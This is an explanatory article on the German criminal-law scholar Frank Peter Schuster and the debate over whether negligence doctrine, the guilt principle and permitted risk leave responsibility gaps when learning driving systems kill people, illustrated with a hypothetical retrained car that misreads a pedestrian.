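# Frank Peter Schuster on responsibility gaps for learning AI under German criminal law

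## Schuster's question and the German law of negligence

Frank Peter Schuster is a professor of criminal law at the University of Würzburg. He writes on automated driving, artificial intelligence (AI) and criminal responsibility, where German lawyers have to apply rules made for human conduct to the behaviour of machines. He asks whether anyone has committed a crime if a machine kills someone and no individual seems to have been careless.

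The question is hardest for learning systems, software whose behaviour comes from training data, and sometimes from its own use, and not only from written rules. Such systems can be opaque, meaning that even their developers may be unable to explain why they produced a given output. Suppose that a learning system steers a car into a pedestrian and kills him. The developers had tested the system thoroughly, the authorities had approved the car, the owner had kept it serviced and the passenger was allowed to read a newspaper. Scholars speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no person is responsible for it. Whether there is a gap in criminal responsibility depends mostly on the German law of negligence (*Fahrlässigkeit*). Negligence is the breach of a duty of care that causes a foreseeable and avoidable harm.

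### Schuster and his texts

Schuster holds the chair of international criminal law, criminal procedure, and economic and tax criminal law at Universität Würzburg. Besides writing about machines, he works on negligence doctrine in general. With Detlev Sternberg-Lieben, he co-wrote the commentary on § 15 of the German Criminal Code (*Strafgesetzbuch*, StGB) in Schönke/Schröder, a standard work among German criminal lawyers. Section 15 requires intent for criminal liability unless the Code expressly makes negligence punishable.

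In December 2015, Schuster took up the subject in a talk titled *Providerhaftung und der Straßenverkehr der Zukunft* ("Provider liability and the road traffic of the future"), which dealt with companies that supply networked cars with maps, weather reports and live traffic data (Schuster, 2015). He turned to car makers in a May 2016 talk, *Das Dilemma-Problem aus Sicht der Automobilhersteller*, which discussed software that has to "choose" whom to hit when a collision can no longer be avoided (Schuster, 2016). Both talks appeared as chapters in *Autonome Systeme und neue Mobilität* (Hilgendorf, 2017), the second as a reply to the criminal lawyer Jan C. Joerden. The journal *RAW* published an article by Schuster on the same emergency algorithms that year.

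Schuster's 2020 chapter, "Künstliche Intelligenz, Automatisierung und strafrechtliche Verantwortung" ("Artificial intelligence, automation and criminal responsibility"), has the title closest to the question of learning machines. It appears at page 387 of *Digitalisierung, Automatisierung, KI und Recht* (Beck, Kusche and Valerius 2020), among the essays on the general part of criminal law. The book marks ten years of RobotRecht, the Würzburg research unit on robots and law that Eric Hilgendorf leads. Schuster's two 2017 chapters are about cars, and the emergency algorithms in the second are instructions that a programmer fixes in advance. What he says there applies to learning systems only where it rests on general doctrine, though much of it does.

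The debate has grown a great deal since. In one footnote, Spilgies (2026) lists six monographs on machines and criminal law from 2021 to 2025. Schiemann (2026), reviewing another book on "machine criminal law", agrees with its finding that existing law runs into difficulties when AI causes harm. According to the publisher's description of *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a 490-page study of German doctrine, the reach of negligence liability is especially disputed.

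### Where the "responsibility gap" comes from

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article and developed the idea in a book, *Automaten als Träger von Rechten* ("Automata as bearers of rights"). Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin (2020), in *Philosophische Überlegungen zur Verantwortung von KI*, reconstruct his argument to attack it. Some machines have to keep learning while in use. Matthias gives the example of a lift that analyses the traffic in its building with a neural network and alters its own algorithms as it runs. He argues that such machines will inevitably make mistakes that neither the manufacturer nor the programmer nor the operator can control. Since he thinks it wrong to hold people responsible for what they cannot control, he concludes that none of them is responsible. He proposes changing the law to make certain machines themselves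 liable, under criminal as well as civil law.

Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin describe the gap a little differently. For them, it can arise when nobody can establish which of the many people involved made the mistake. If one of six engineers was careless and the evidence does not show which, a crime may well have occurred, but the prosecution cannot prove who committed it. If all six were careful, there was no crime. German courts would acquit in both cases, but better record-keeping could help only in the first.

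They also object that Matthias's conclusion does not follow in law, because several kinds of legal liability require no fault. This objection holds for compensation but not for punishment, because of the structure of the negligence offences and the constitution.

### How a court examines negligent killing and injury

Negligently causing a death carries up to five years in prison or a fine (§ 222 StGB), and negligent bodily injury carries a maximum of three years (§ 229 StGB). Brian Valerius, a criminal lawyer then at Bayreuth, opens Hilgendorf's volume by outlining how these offences apply to autonomous cars. He notes that accidents that only damage property usually stay outside criminal law, since negligent damage is not an offence. When people are harmed, the charge is normally negligence and only exceptionally intent. In his own chapter, Schuster points out that the offence of dangerous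 interference with road traffic (§ 315b StGB) reaches further. It can be committed negligently, and endangering someone else's property is enough if the property is of significant value, which on the prevailing view means about 750 euros. German courts decided only 1,067 cases under § 315b in 2014, out of some 179,000 traffic offences, but Schuster thinks networked driving could make the provision more important than it has ever been.

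For § 222 and § 229, a court works through a series of steps, which textbooks arrange in slightly different orders. It starts with causation, asking whether the victim would have come to harm without the defendant's conduct. If a driver looks at a phone and hits a cyclist, the driver meets this test because the collision would not have happened without him. The test is very wide, since the collision would not have happened without the people who built the car either, so it is mostly the later steps that determine who is liable.

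According to Valerius, a court determines the duty of care by asking what a prudent and conscientious person from the defendant's walk of life would have done in the situation as it stood before the accident. A motorist who relies on cruise control, for example, still has to watch the speedometer, and a court in Hamm refused to accept a defective cruise control as an excuse for speeding. Traffic regulations supply much of the standard for drivers. In industry, where there are fewer written rules, courts look to the current state of science and technology. Technical guidelines are evidence of that state, but they can be out of date, so a manufacturer who follows all of them may still have been careless. Universität Würzburg's *Infobrief Strafrechtliche Produkthaftung*, a briefing on criminal product liability, adds that the more important the endangered interests are, the more effort a producer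 must make to protect them.

Civil law also influences this standard. Valerius cites the Federal Court of Justice's 1990 leather spray case, a leading decision on dangerous products. The judges saw some reason to think that the duties behind civil product liability also underlie criminal responsibility.

The harm must also have been foreseeable. A driver who passes children playing ball at the kerb has to expect that one of them will run after the ball. It is enough that a careful person would have allowed for the result and the broad course of events, even if not for every detail. How broadly a court may describe that course becomes a central dispute once the "driver" is a learning system.

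The court then turns to objective attribution (*objektive Zurechnung*), the test of whether the harm counts as the defendant's doing. The defendant must have created a risk of which the law disapproves, and that same risk must have materialised in the harm. If a lorry driver overtakes a cyclist too closely, but the cyclist is so drunk that he would have fallen under the wheels even at the proper distance, his death is not the result of the driver's breach. Attribution also fails if the defendant created only a permitted risk (*erlaubtes Risiko*), a danger that people may create if they take the required precautions. Schuster sees a further limit where other people intervene. He thinks security duties for data providers could serve as a standard of care in criminal law, but doubts that every remote accident, such as one that a hacker caused on purpose, would be attributable to the provider.

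The court considers personal guilt last. At this step it looks at the defendant's own knowledge and abilities, rather than those of a careful person in the same position, as it did in the earlier steps. For example, a driver whose undiagnosed illness has slowed her reactions brakes later than a careful driver would. She is not to blame if she had no sign of the illness and could not have done better.

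The prosecution has to establish all of this against a particular human being. In Hilgendorf's volume, Schuster applies this to the company behind a "traffic cloud", the shared data store on which networked cars would rely. The prosecution must show which measures the provider should have taken and that they would have prevented the accident. He writes that this will not always succeed unless the provider itself is responsible for the false data. Providers have to check and supervise, but in principle they may trust employees and suppliers whom they have chosen carefully. Nobody is responsible for the unavoidable outlier (*Ausreißer*) in mass traffic, because nobody has created an impermissible risk. Schuster thus accepted in 2017 that a technical failure can injure people without the provider committing an offence. He did not treat this as a fault in the law, and concluded that existing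 law looked surprisingly well equipped.

Valerius adds that several people can be criminally liable for the same accident, but that it is equally possible for nobody to be, despite the widespread wish to name a culprit. The accident is then simply a misfortune. He gives the example of a child who jumps into the road from between parked cars, where neither the driver nor the vehicle could have detected the child. Such deaths occurred in ordinary traffic long before software was involved. A responsibility gap therefore counts as a special defect only if learning systems make such cases much more common, or if people who ought to have known better escape liability because of them. A Duncker & Humblot monograph on vehicle makers covers self-learning systems in its discussion of the limits of a manufacturer's liability, along with foreseeability, objective attribution and individual breach of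 duty.

### No punishment without guilt

A legislature might try to close the gap with strict liability, which doesn't require blame. The maker or owner of a learning system would then be guilty of an offence whenever the system killed, however careful that person had been. The guilt principle (*Schuldprinzip*) rules this out in German criminal law. It is the constitutional rule that the state may punish only people who are personally to blame.

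In his reply to Joerden in Hilgendorf's volume, Schuster states the rule in its Latin form, *nulla poena sine culpa*, and concludes that it rules out criminal liability of the vehicle's keeper without fault. (He traces the formula to a variation on a phrase that the jurist Feuerbach used in 1801, so it is not Roman.) He supports the rule with a line of decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court, including the Lisbon judgment of 2009, in which the court tied the guilt principle to human dignity and counted it among the parts of the constitution that not even an amendment may remove. A statute that imposed strict criminal liability for AI would therefore fail, no matter how large the majority that passed it.

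"Guilt" in this sense is a normative concept rather than a feeling or a state of mind. Schiemann (2025), reviewing a volume on the guilt principle, reports a dispute about how German doctrine came to this view. Two contributors, Montenegro and Renzikowski, deny that there was ever a major shift from a psychological to a normative concept of guilt. They see a more consistent use of Reinhard Frank's older thesis that guilt is a form of disapproval. Negligence requires the normative concept because a driver who never noticed a danger had no guilty thoughts about it. She can be reproached only on the ground that she should have noticed it and was able to. The opacity of a learning system gives its makers a reason to say that they were unable to notice the danger.

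### Compensation without a culprit

Compensation follows other rules. Under § 7 of the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, StVG), the keeper of a vehicle (*Halter*) must compensate people whom it injures. The keeper is the person who runs the vehicle on their own account, often but not always its owner. They are liable regardless of fault, and only force majeure releases them. Section 115 of the Insurance Contract Act (VVG) lets the victim claim directly from the keeper's compulsory insurer. In the case of the pedestrian, the insurer would have to pay even if no one involved had been at fault.

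Schuster defends this arrangement in Hilgendorf's volume on the grounds that an autonomous car is a source of danger, the keeper draws most of the benefit from it, and the keeper can and must insure the risk. He considers it legitimate to make the keeper pay even for unavoidable harm, and sees no liability gaps in German civil law. Manufacturers would be involved mainly later, when the insurer tries to recover its money from them.

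Contract law differs even more from the criminal rules. If a car buyer had a support contract with the data provider, the provider would be liable for the carelessness of its helpers, including outside map companies, as if it were its own (§ 278 of the Civil Code, BGB). The provider would also have to prove that it was not at fault, whereas normally the injured party must prove fault (§ 280 BGB). The customer would not have to identify the person who made the mistake. A prosecutor cannot rely on any of these rules, so the same faulty map can lead to a large payment without a conviction.

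Schuster does not consider compensation sufficient. He argues that money rarely undoes physical or psychological injury, and that if the victim dies at once, there is hardly any claim for pain and suffering to inherit. The legislature softened this in July 2017 by introducing a separate payment for bereaved relatives. He adds that civil law does not aim to punish or prevent, and that these are at most welcome side effects. These are good reasons to keep criminal law available for people who were careless, but they give no reason to punish anyone who was not, and Schuster does not use them to argue for that.

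In his 2016 slides, Schuster accordingly ruled out criminal liability without fault for the keeper and any criminal liability for the autonomous system itself, even under future legislation. He also generally ruled out liability for negligence by the "driver". For manufacturers and developers, he noted severe risks, marked with a question mark, up to a charge of intentional killing under § 212 StGB.

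## Who can be blamed when a learning system kills

Suppose a German company makes self-driving cars. Every few months, its engineers use camera footage from the cars to retrain the perception software, which recognises what is on the road. A week after an update, at dusk, a woman steps into the street with a roll of carpet on her shoulder. The software classifies her as part of a road sign, so the car does not brake, and she dies. The engineers can reproduce the error in the laboratory, but they cannot tell which of the new images led to it.

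The possible defendants are the driver, the keeper, the technical supervisor whom German law now requires for driverless cars, the companies that supplied data, the developers, and the managers who released the update. Schuster, writing between 2015 and 2017 about automated cars in general, thought the serious risks lay with the makers. The legislature has since rewritten the Road Traffic Act, and software that changes after the sale raises problems that a fixed program does not.

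### Driver, keeper and supervisor

In Hilgendorf's volume, Schuster argues that people inside a car can be responsible only as far as they can control the automated system. In his view, merely setting a fully automated car in motion is no longer careless once the authorities have approved it for the road. Brian Valerius, in the same volume, doubts whether a fully autonomous car has a driver at all. With less automated cars, he warns against relying on assistance systems that are not switched on. He once let his car roll backwards out of a parking space in neutral while waiting for warning tones that sound only in reverse gear.

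The legislature settled much of the driver's legal position in 2017. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains the rules using an international scale from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (a car that can drive itself wherever a human could). At level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. According to a Bundestag printed paper, a driver who turns away from the traffic in such a car may still be acting negligently. If the carpet case happened at level 2, the driver would be the obvious defendant.

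At level 3, the car can take over in certain situations, and the driver may turn to other things. She is still legally the driver, because § 1a(4) StVG (as published by Haufe) extends that status to anyone who activates the automated driving function and uses it to control the car, even without steering by hand. She must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system prompts her, or when obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using it no longer exist. The system gave no prompt in the carpet case, so unless the car had already been behaving strangely for some time, the driver broke no duty and Schuster's result holds.

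Even a prompt to take over might come too late for the driver to react. The research service puts the usual warning time at a few seconds. Susanne Beck, in *Die Diffusion strafrechtlicher Verantwortlichkeit durch Digitalisierung und Lernende Systeme* (2020), cites reaction times of 6 to 26 seconds for people who only monitor a largely self-driving car. If a driver needs ten seconds and gets four, a conviction for negligence would fail because she could not have avoided the death.

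Level 4 cars need no driver in areas the authorities have approved for them. A 2021 amendment admitted them to public roads and distributed the driver's duties among other people. Kleemann and Arzt (2021) observe in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland* that it deals mainly with keepers, and apparently with commercial ones, since a private person who wants a car for personal use could hardly meet the requirements. The keeper has to maintain the systems and ensure that someone carries out the technical supervision. Valerius had already derived a similar duty from general law, because the keeper is in charge of a source of danger. In his view, a keeper who skips the recommended service or hands over a car with defective sensors can be liable for any resulting injuries. In the carpet case, the keeper had the car serviced and installed the update on time, but the update itself was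 the problem, and a keeper has no means of testing it.

The technical supervisor is a person who can switch off a driverless car remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. Supervisors have to respond when the car reports a difficulty, but do not have to watch every journey. This arrangement depends on the car detecting its own limits, which the definition of level 4 assumes. If the software confidently classifies a woman as a road sign, the supervisor receives no report, and would have broken a duty only by ignoring an earlier warning, such as a report of a failing camera. Schuster's texts predate this role, but his test of control leads to the same answer.

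A supervisor can also have formal authority but little real control. Beck describes how a machine biases the person making a choice by preselecting the options, and how time pressure can make responsible reflection almost impossible. Her example is Facebook staff who had three seconds to judge a post without seeing its context. If a company gives one supervisor so many cars that she approves manoeuvres that quickly, those who organised her work are the more plausible defendants.

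The law is still changing. A 2025 regulation permits remote driving, and a January 2026 government bill replaces the statutory term "highly or fully automated" with "automated". The Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz lists a further amendment of 12 May 2026 in its current text of the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909). The market has also moved away from private drivers. According to the parliamentary research service, Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would drop their level 3 systems because of high costs and low demand, while other German manufacturers planned to launch robotaxis that year. If the carpet case reaches a German court, it is therefore more likely to involve a fleet company as keeper and nobody at the wheel.

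### Data providers and makers

Schuster's chapter on providers deals with networked cars that exchange data with a "traffic cloud", and part of it closely fits fleet data. German law exempted some internet companies from liability for other people's content. Schuster thinks the cloud's operator could not use these exemptions for data that came from map companies or from the sensors of its customers' cars. An operator who processes such data and merges them into its own service, so that users can no longer tell where they came from, has adopted them as its own. European rules have since replaced the Telemedia Act that he was interpreting, but his point is about control, and a company that trains software on its customers' footage has at least as much control over the result.

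Losing an exemption does not make the operator guilty. According to Schuster's 2015 slides, the provider must also have breached its own duty of care, which it can do through poor supervision or a poor choice of helpers. Suppose an outside firm labelled the images for the update and marked several hundred people carrying large objects as "sign". A data manager who hired the firm without checking its record, or never looked at a sample of its work, may be liable. If she chose the firm carefully and sampled its work properly but still missed the mislabelled images, the error would be one of the unavoidable outliers for which Schuster holds nobody responsible.

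In his 2016 slides, Schuster raises a possible charge of intentional killing against programmers who decide in advance whom a car should hit when a collision is unavoidable. But nobody at the company decided that the car should hit people with carpets, so the likely charge is negligent killing.

Valerius sorts the maker's duties according to the rules on product liability. Makers must avoid errors in design and production, give proper instructions, monitor the product after the sale, and recall it if necessary. He judges programming by the state of science and technology when the maker introduces it. For a car with fixed software, this is usually around the time of sale. If a company retrains its software four times a year, each new version counts as a new introduction and has to meet the standard at that time.

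The duty to observe the product matters even more. The Universität Würzburg briefing on product liability concedes that no manufacturer or licensing authority can foresee every interaction between a product and people, however extensive the tests. It concludes that the law may tolerate some design errors, but that those who profit from the sale must remain responsible under criminal law afterwards. If the fleet had reported three near misses with people carrying furniture in the week after the update, and the company had left the new version running, the prosecution would have a much simpler case, because it could rely on what the managers knew that week without having to explain the software.

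### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

Baran Kızılırmak's Würzburg dissertation, *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence*, supervised by Hilgendorf, groups the special difficulties of such cases by whether they arise before or after the accident. Before it, humans have less control over the system and cannot fully predict what it will do. Afterwards, the system's opacity makes the accident hard to explain. Kızılırmak regards control as the core of liability and expects his analysis to stay valid unless humans give up control completely.

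Developers know before any accident that they cannot predict everything a learning system will do. This creates a paradox, because one could conclude either that they could not foresee a particular death or that they must expect any death at all. Andreas Matthias, who argues that there is a responsibility gap, takes the first view.

The opening chapter of Gless and Whalen-Bridge's *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law* (2024) considers the opposite answer, that merely exposing people to a somewhat unpredictable and therefore potentially dangerous robot might be negligent if nobody can reconstruct the path from the original algorithm to the robot's conduct. The chapter describes this as reasonable when such robots first reach the market, but questions whether it is a good long-term rule. It argues for strict licensing and compensation without proof of fault, and would abandon punishing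 people just for developing and selling robots that learn.

Milan Schäfer takes a position between the two in *Artificial Intelligence und Strafrecht* (2024), a doctoral thesis from Mainz on makers' liability for injuries caused by deep neural networks, the layered learning software behind most current AI. According to *Milan Schäfer*, Schiemann's detailed review of the book (2025), Schäfer accepts that the general risk of a harmful wrong decision is foreseeable. But he treats foreseeability only as an indication of negligence and decides by weighing the interests at stake, because a test based on foreseeability alone would also forbid systems that do a task better than any human. If a statute already prohibits the conduct, that usually decides the outcome. Schäfer therefore considers it negligent at present to sell or operate a level 5 car at all, since German law does not admit them.

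Schäfer's approach fits the law of negligence better than either extreme. Since only the broad course of events has to be foreseeable, the result depends on how broadly a court describes it. Every developer of such software could foresee that it might fail to recognise a person on the road, but nobody could foresee that it would classify a woman with a carpet as a sign because of certain images in the spring update. Matthias's argument depends on something close to the narrow description, which German courts do not require even for ordinary accidents. Under the broad description, harm is foreseeable in almost every case, so courts have to use the duty of care to distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

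The duty of care for retrained software can be quite specific. Engineers know that retraining may improve a system on average but remove an ability that the previous version had. They cannot predict which ability will be lost, but they can test the new version on scenes that the old one handled correctly. If the company skipped this test, its developers cannot use the unpredictability of learning systems as an excuse, because the test is meant to catch losses that nobody can predict.

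Treating every harm as foreseeable creates a further problem. Under German law, a person who recognises that death is possible and accepts it acts with intent. Schäfer argues that a maker who deliberately programs a system to injure people can have intent without knowing who the victim will be or how the system will reach its decision. Schiemann asks whether, once the makers know that a system cannot be fully controlled, any harm it causes would always, or at least too often, count as an intentional crime. Convicting a developer of an intentional crime when she had tested the update and trusted it would be far out of proportion to the wrong. It is therefore essential to examine separately whether she accepted the danger or seriously trusted that nothing would happen.

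### Opacity and the leather spray case

Long before neural networks, German judges dealt with a case in which a product harmed people through an unexplained mechanism. From late 1980, a manufacturer of shoe and leather care products received reports that people had fallen ill after using its sprays. Their symptoms ranged from coughing and fever to life-threatening fluid in the lungs. The company's tests did not identify a harmful ingredient. In May 1981, its managing directors decided to keep selling the sprays unless further investigation revealed a real defect. More customers fell ill after that decision.

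The Federal Court of Justice decided the case, known as *Lederspray*, in 1990 (BGHSt 37, 106). The directors argued that nobody had identified the substance responsible. The court held that if the trial judges had ruled out all other possible causes, they could find that the spray had caused the illnesses without knowing which ingredient was harmful or how it caused the harm. But a court can rule out all other causes only if it knows what they are. The finding was persuasive mainly because many people had fallen ill in the same way soon after using the same kind of product.

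The carpet case is easier in this respect because the car clearly killed the woman, and only the reason for the software's error is obscure. Schäfer likewise argues that opacity leaves open at most how the sale or use of the system led to the injury, and that the causal connection itself is unbroken. On Schäfer's view, the developers also cannot argue that the car's own decision broke the connection, because an AI system is not a responsible third party. *Lederspray* would be more useful where it is unclear whether the system caused the harm at all, for example if patients deteriorated after a learning system had recommended their doses. A single death after such a recommendation might not be enough, since there would be no series of similar cases to support the inference.

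The prosecution must also show that proper care would have prevented the death, and this is the harder problem. Suppose the developers carelessly left most of the footage taken at dusk out of the update. Experts now retrain the software ten times with the missing footage and replay the accident. Because training is partly random, eight versions brake for the woman and two do not. Careful work would probably have saved her, but German courts require near certainty and give the defendant the benefit of the doubt, so on these figures they would have to acquit. The criminal lawyer Claus Roxin has long argued that it should be enough for the breach to have clearly increased the risk. His rule would allow a conviction here, but the courts have not adopted it, and critics object that it turns an offence of causing harm into one of creating danger.

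Schäfer thinks this proof will usually cause no special difficulty with AI. He looks at the decision to release the system rather than the mistake in its training. A maker who sells a system that does not meet the legal requirements should not have sold it, and without the sale there would have been no accident. He makes an exception for harm that would have happened even if the system had worked perfectly, for example if the woman had stepped out too late for any car to stop.

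If the update in the carpet case should have stayed in the laboratory, the experts have to test the previous version, which the cars would have kept using. That version still exists and no longer changes, so a single replay of the accident shows whether it would have braked. If it would have, the person who released the update cannot rely on statistics in his defence. If it would also have hit the woman, his lawyer can argue that the careless release made no difference, much as in the case of the lorry driver and the drunk cyclist.

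However, a replay requires recordings. The 2017 amendment requires cars to store data on the automated system's activity to help explain accidents. These data can show whether the driver or the system was in control, but they are of little help in reconstructing what the cameras captured.

### Many contributors

Beck uses a case much like this one. A self-driving taxi fails to see a white lorry standing across the road in bright sunlight, hits it and is thrown onto the pavement, where it severely injures a pedestrian. The programmer had never thought of such a situation, the licensing authority had inspected the car, and the taxi driver was watching a film. Beck worries that harm often results only from many small contributions, which makes it harder to attribute it to one person and to prove what that person did. In their opening chapter, Gless and Whalen-Bridge call a "diffusion of responsibility"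 almost impossible to avoid.

The principle of reliance (*Vertrauensgrundsatz*) adds to this effect. People who divide up work may generally trust the others to do their part properly until they have reason to doubt it. The developer relies on the labelling firm, the test team on the developer, and the manager on the test team. Without the principle, everyone would have to check everything, and nobody could build anything complicated. But it also means that when several people fail to catch a mistake, the person who made it may be the only one who breached a duty. Kızılırmak examines whether people may rely on autonomous systems in the same way, and whether such systems may be designed to rely on people or on each other.

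In *Lederspray*, the court limited how far people can avoid blame by acting in a group. Each director could have argued that his silence changed nothing because he would have lost a vote on a recall. The court rejected this defence, under which a unanimous board could never be guilty. It held that each director had to do everything possible and reasonable to bring about the recall, and could not excuse himself by assuming that the others would have refused. In the carpet case, the same reasoning would apply to five managers who voted for the update despite having a report that recognition had become worse at dusk. It would not apply if they had received a report that showed no problems, because the directors in *Lederspray* knew about the complaints.

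Schäfer's remaining gap concerns people lower in the hierarchy who make a mistake during development but neither sell nor use the system, and do not release their own contribution for the next stage, such as an assistant who mislabels images for a colleague to approve. Schäfer expects that the technology may make it impossible to prove that the mistake led to the death. He is prepared to accept that a few such people go unpunished, because criminal law was never meant to cover every wrong. Schiemann wonders whether their conduct deserves punishment at all. Schäfer concludes that present criminal law can "by and large" cope with the new technology.

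Like the case of the six engineers, the carpet case can therefore end without a conviction for two reasons. In one version, nobody broke a duty. The company used suitable data, tested the update against earlier scenes, found no decline, and watched the fleet closely, and the woman was the first person the software misread in this way. Kızılırmak's central question is whether, in such a case, the law may treat the risks of useful autonomous systems as permissible even if nobody is then liable.

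In the other version, someone deleted the dusk footage to meet a deadline, and the company's records do not show who. The court must acquit the whole team, but the prosecution can still consider charging a manager who supervised the team badly or allowed the update without the necessary tests. It cannot charge someone merely for failing to keep records, because § 222 StGB punishes only carelessness that causes the death. A complete log would have identified the culprit after the accident but would not have prevented it.

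## Permitted risk and the programming of unavoidable collisions

Under the doctrine of permitted risk, a German court cannot convict anyone for the woman's death in the carpet case if everyone involved was careful. The state allows motor traffic, for example, because it is so useful, even though 3,459 people died on German roads in 2015. In return, it requires precautions.

Hilgendorf, in his chapter of the 2017 volume, credits the first detailed analysis of permitted risk to Karl Binding, who wrote in 1919 that the more indispensable an activity is, the more risk people may take in pursuing it. Hilgendorf's modern examples are seat belts and airbags, which save many lives and occasionally kill someone. Nobody blames the makers if they built them as safely as the state of technology allowed. The victim still does not have to put up with the danger, so a pedestrian may defend herself against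 a car whose maker did nothing wrong.

The Basel legal scholar Fateh-Moghadam (2019), in *Innovationsverantwortung im Strafrecht*, explains why learning machines make this line harder to draw. He draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who observed that people distinguish natural events, in which they see no will at work, from events that result from purposeful human action. A natural event can be a misfortune, but only human action can be a wrong. A car that mistakes a woman for a road sign fits neither group well, since people built it but nobody intended the mistake. Under the doctrine of permitted risk, the answer depends on the precautions people took. Like Valerius, Beck accepts in the 2017 volume that an accident may then have no culprit. She thinks society has to live with this if it wants the technology, even though it may be hard for the victims.

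### Who sets the threshold

No single body decides how much risk the law permits. The Würzburg briefing on product liability, *Strafrechtliche Produktverantwortung für Softwarefehler bei autonomen Systemen* (2019), starts with the maker, whose product must be as safe as a careful manufacturer would have made it after weighing the danger to users against the cost of more safety. If automation reduces dangers that people already accept, nobody may expect absolute safety from the first day. The briefing also warns against overestimating how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known. It says civil courts are likely to set a somewhat higher standard than criminal courts, because makers can insure against damages.

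Beck adds three considerations for the test phase of a new technology: who benefits from it, how well the person concerned can control it, and whether they have used every available means of reducing the risk. She allows less risk to bystanders than to people who chose to take part. In 2017, she thought no generally accepted threshold existed yet for fully autonomous cars.

Technical standards make the test more concrete, but a maker who follows them may still be careless. Hilgendorf points out that a standard may not fit the case. Suppose a standard requires perception software to recognise pedestrians in a fixed set of scenes. If the engineers know from fleet reports that none of the scenes includes a pedestrian carrying a large object, meeting the standard does not excuse them for ignoring the reports.

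Official approval carries more weight. In Schuster's view, it brings the sale of a vehicle, as well as its use, within the permitted risk. For fully automated vehicles, the EU's 2022 approval rules (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426), as adopted, set an indicative benchmark of one death per ten million hours of operation, which a manufacturer may replace with another if it can justify the change. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would reach ten million hours in 1,000 days. One death in that time would meet the benchmark, but carelessness could still have caused it, because the benchmark applies to the fleet and not to the individual accident. A company could not rely on an approval that it obtained by withholding bad test results, or on one that did not cover the update.

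Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts vehicles under the type-approval rules from nearly all of the Act's detailed duties for high-risk systems, which include risk management, suitable training data, logging and human oversight. The maker in the carpet case therefore does not owe these duties directly under the Act, though the Commission must take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules. For AI in medical devices, the Act as adopted imposes the duties directly, but only from August 2027, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year. Once the duties apply, a criminal court could use them much as it uses technical standards, as evidence of what a careful maker does.

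### Monitoring and recall

Makers must keep monitoring a product after its release, even if they released it with care. The Würzburg briefing describes this duty as a kind of obligation they owe in return for being allowed to take some risk. If they learn of a new danger, they may have to warn users, stop selling the product or recall it. A manager who knows of a dangerous defect and still sells the product, or fails to recall it, might even be charged with intentionally causing harm.

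Makers must always fix the defect before delivering new systems, but it is less clear whether they must also repair existing systems free of charge. According to the briefing, lawyers discuss such a duty in tort law, at least where a repair is necessary to avert the danger effectively. Warnings about software can create problems too, since announcing a security hole may attract attackers. In the carpet case, the company would have little excuse for delay, because it could probably return the whole fleet to the previous version overnight.

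### The switchman and the programmer

In the cases so far, the makers wanted the car to avoid everyone. Permitted risk is harder to invoke if they decide in advance whom the car should hit when it cannot avoid everyone. Joerden approaches this question through a case that the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel introduced in 1951. In Joerden's version, a train with 100 passengers is about to run into a munitions train. A switchman can divert the passenger train to another track, where it will kill five workers.

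Most German lawyers think that the switchman may not sacrifice five workers to save a hundred people. Section 34 StGB justifies harm in an emergency only if the interest a person protects substantially outweighs the one he sacrifices. German law does not weigh lives against each other, so a hundred lives do not outweigh five. The switchman would probably escape punishment, because the prevailing view excuses someone in such a desperate position. His act would still be unlawful, and Joerden concludes that a passer-by with a rifle could lawfully shoot him to save the workers.

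Joerden then considers a self-driving car that cannot brake in time when another car, with five people inside, rolls out of a garage exit in front of it. It can only hit the other car or swerve onto the pavement, where a child is playing. He concludes that the software must keep the car on course, even though the five people will die. A programmer who programs it to swerve cannot claim the switchman's excuse, because he is under no acute pressure when he writes the program. Joerden also rejects using a random generator to make the choice, which he compares to deciding at random whether a car drives through town at the legal 50 km/h or at 100.

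Schuster opens his reply by explaining that his task is to take the side of the new technology, and he offers several of his solutions only tentatively. He is concerned that programmers could be charged with intentional killing, for example if they make a car hit a cyclist rather than a group of small children. He writes that no programmer will want to run that risk. He also doubts that human drivers offer much guidance, since they usually react by reflex in an emergency.

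Schuster finds three principles behind the German solution to the switchman case: lives have equal rank and nobody may add them up, secured legal positions outrank mere hopes of rescue, and acts weigh more than omissions.

Schuster keeps the principle that lives have equal rank. Without it, he argues, the state could require a healthy person to give up their heart, lungs, kidneys and liver to save five patients. But equal rank alone does not settle what the switchman should do, since it applies to both the workers and the passengers. The protection of secured positions and the greater weight of acts over omissions decide the case against the passengers, and Schuster thinks neither applies to a programmer.

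The workers have a secured position because they happen to be standing on a safe track. When a programmer writes the software, nobody has such a position yet, and the same person might later be the lone pedestrian or a member of the group. The switchman can also leave the lever alone, but a programmer who continues his work cannot do nothing, because "brake without steering" is as much an instruction as "steer left". Schuster adds that on a bend it is unclear what going straight on means, because the car could follow the lane or carry on into the field.

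His point about acts is convincing. Hilgendorf also rejects the idea that driving straight into someone is an omission, since a person who shoots at a target does not merely omit to shoot past it. The argument about secured positions is weaker. Although nobody has such a position when the car is programmed, the instruction takes effect at the time of the accident, when the child on the pavement does have one.

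### Prohibitions that collide

If every version of the program would kill someone, the programmer faces several prohibitions and cannot obey them all. German law recognises a similar collision between duties to act. A lifeguard who can save only one of two drowning swimmers is not punishable for the death of the other, because the law does not demand the impossible. Schuster compares this to the allocation of donor livers. In 2015, 1,233 patients were on the waiting list and only 730 livers were available, but the staff allocating them committed no offence against the patients who received none.

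Some scholars deny that prohibitions can collide in this way, citing the eighteenth-century philosopher Christian Wolff, who declared that prohibitive laws never conflict. Joerden explains that a person can obey any number of prohibitions by doing nothing. Schuster answers with the example of a driver trapped at a junction of four one-way streets after the traffic layout changes. He also imagines a crush like the one at the 2010 Love Parade, where the crowd pushes someone forward so that he must step on one fallen person or another. In his view, the law must leave such people some way out.

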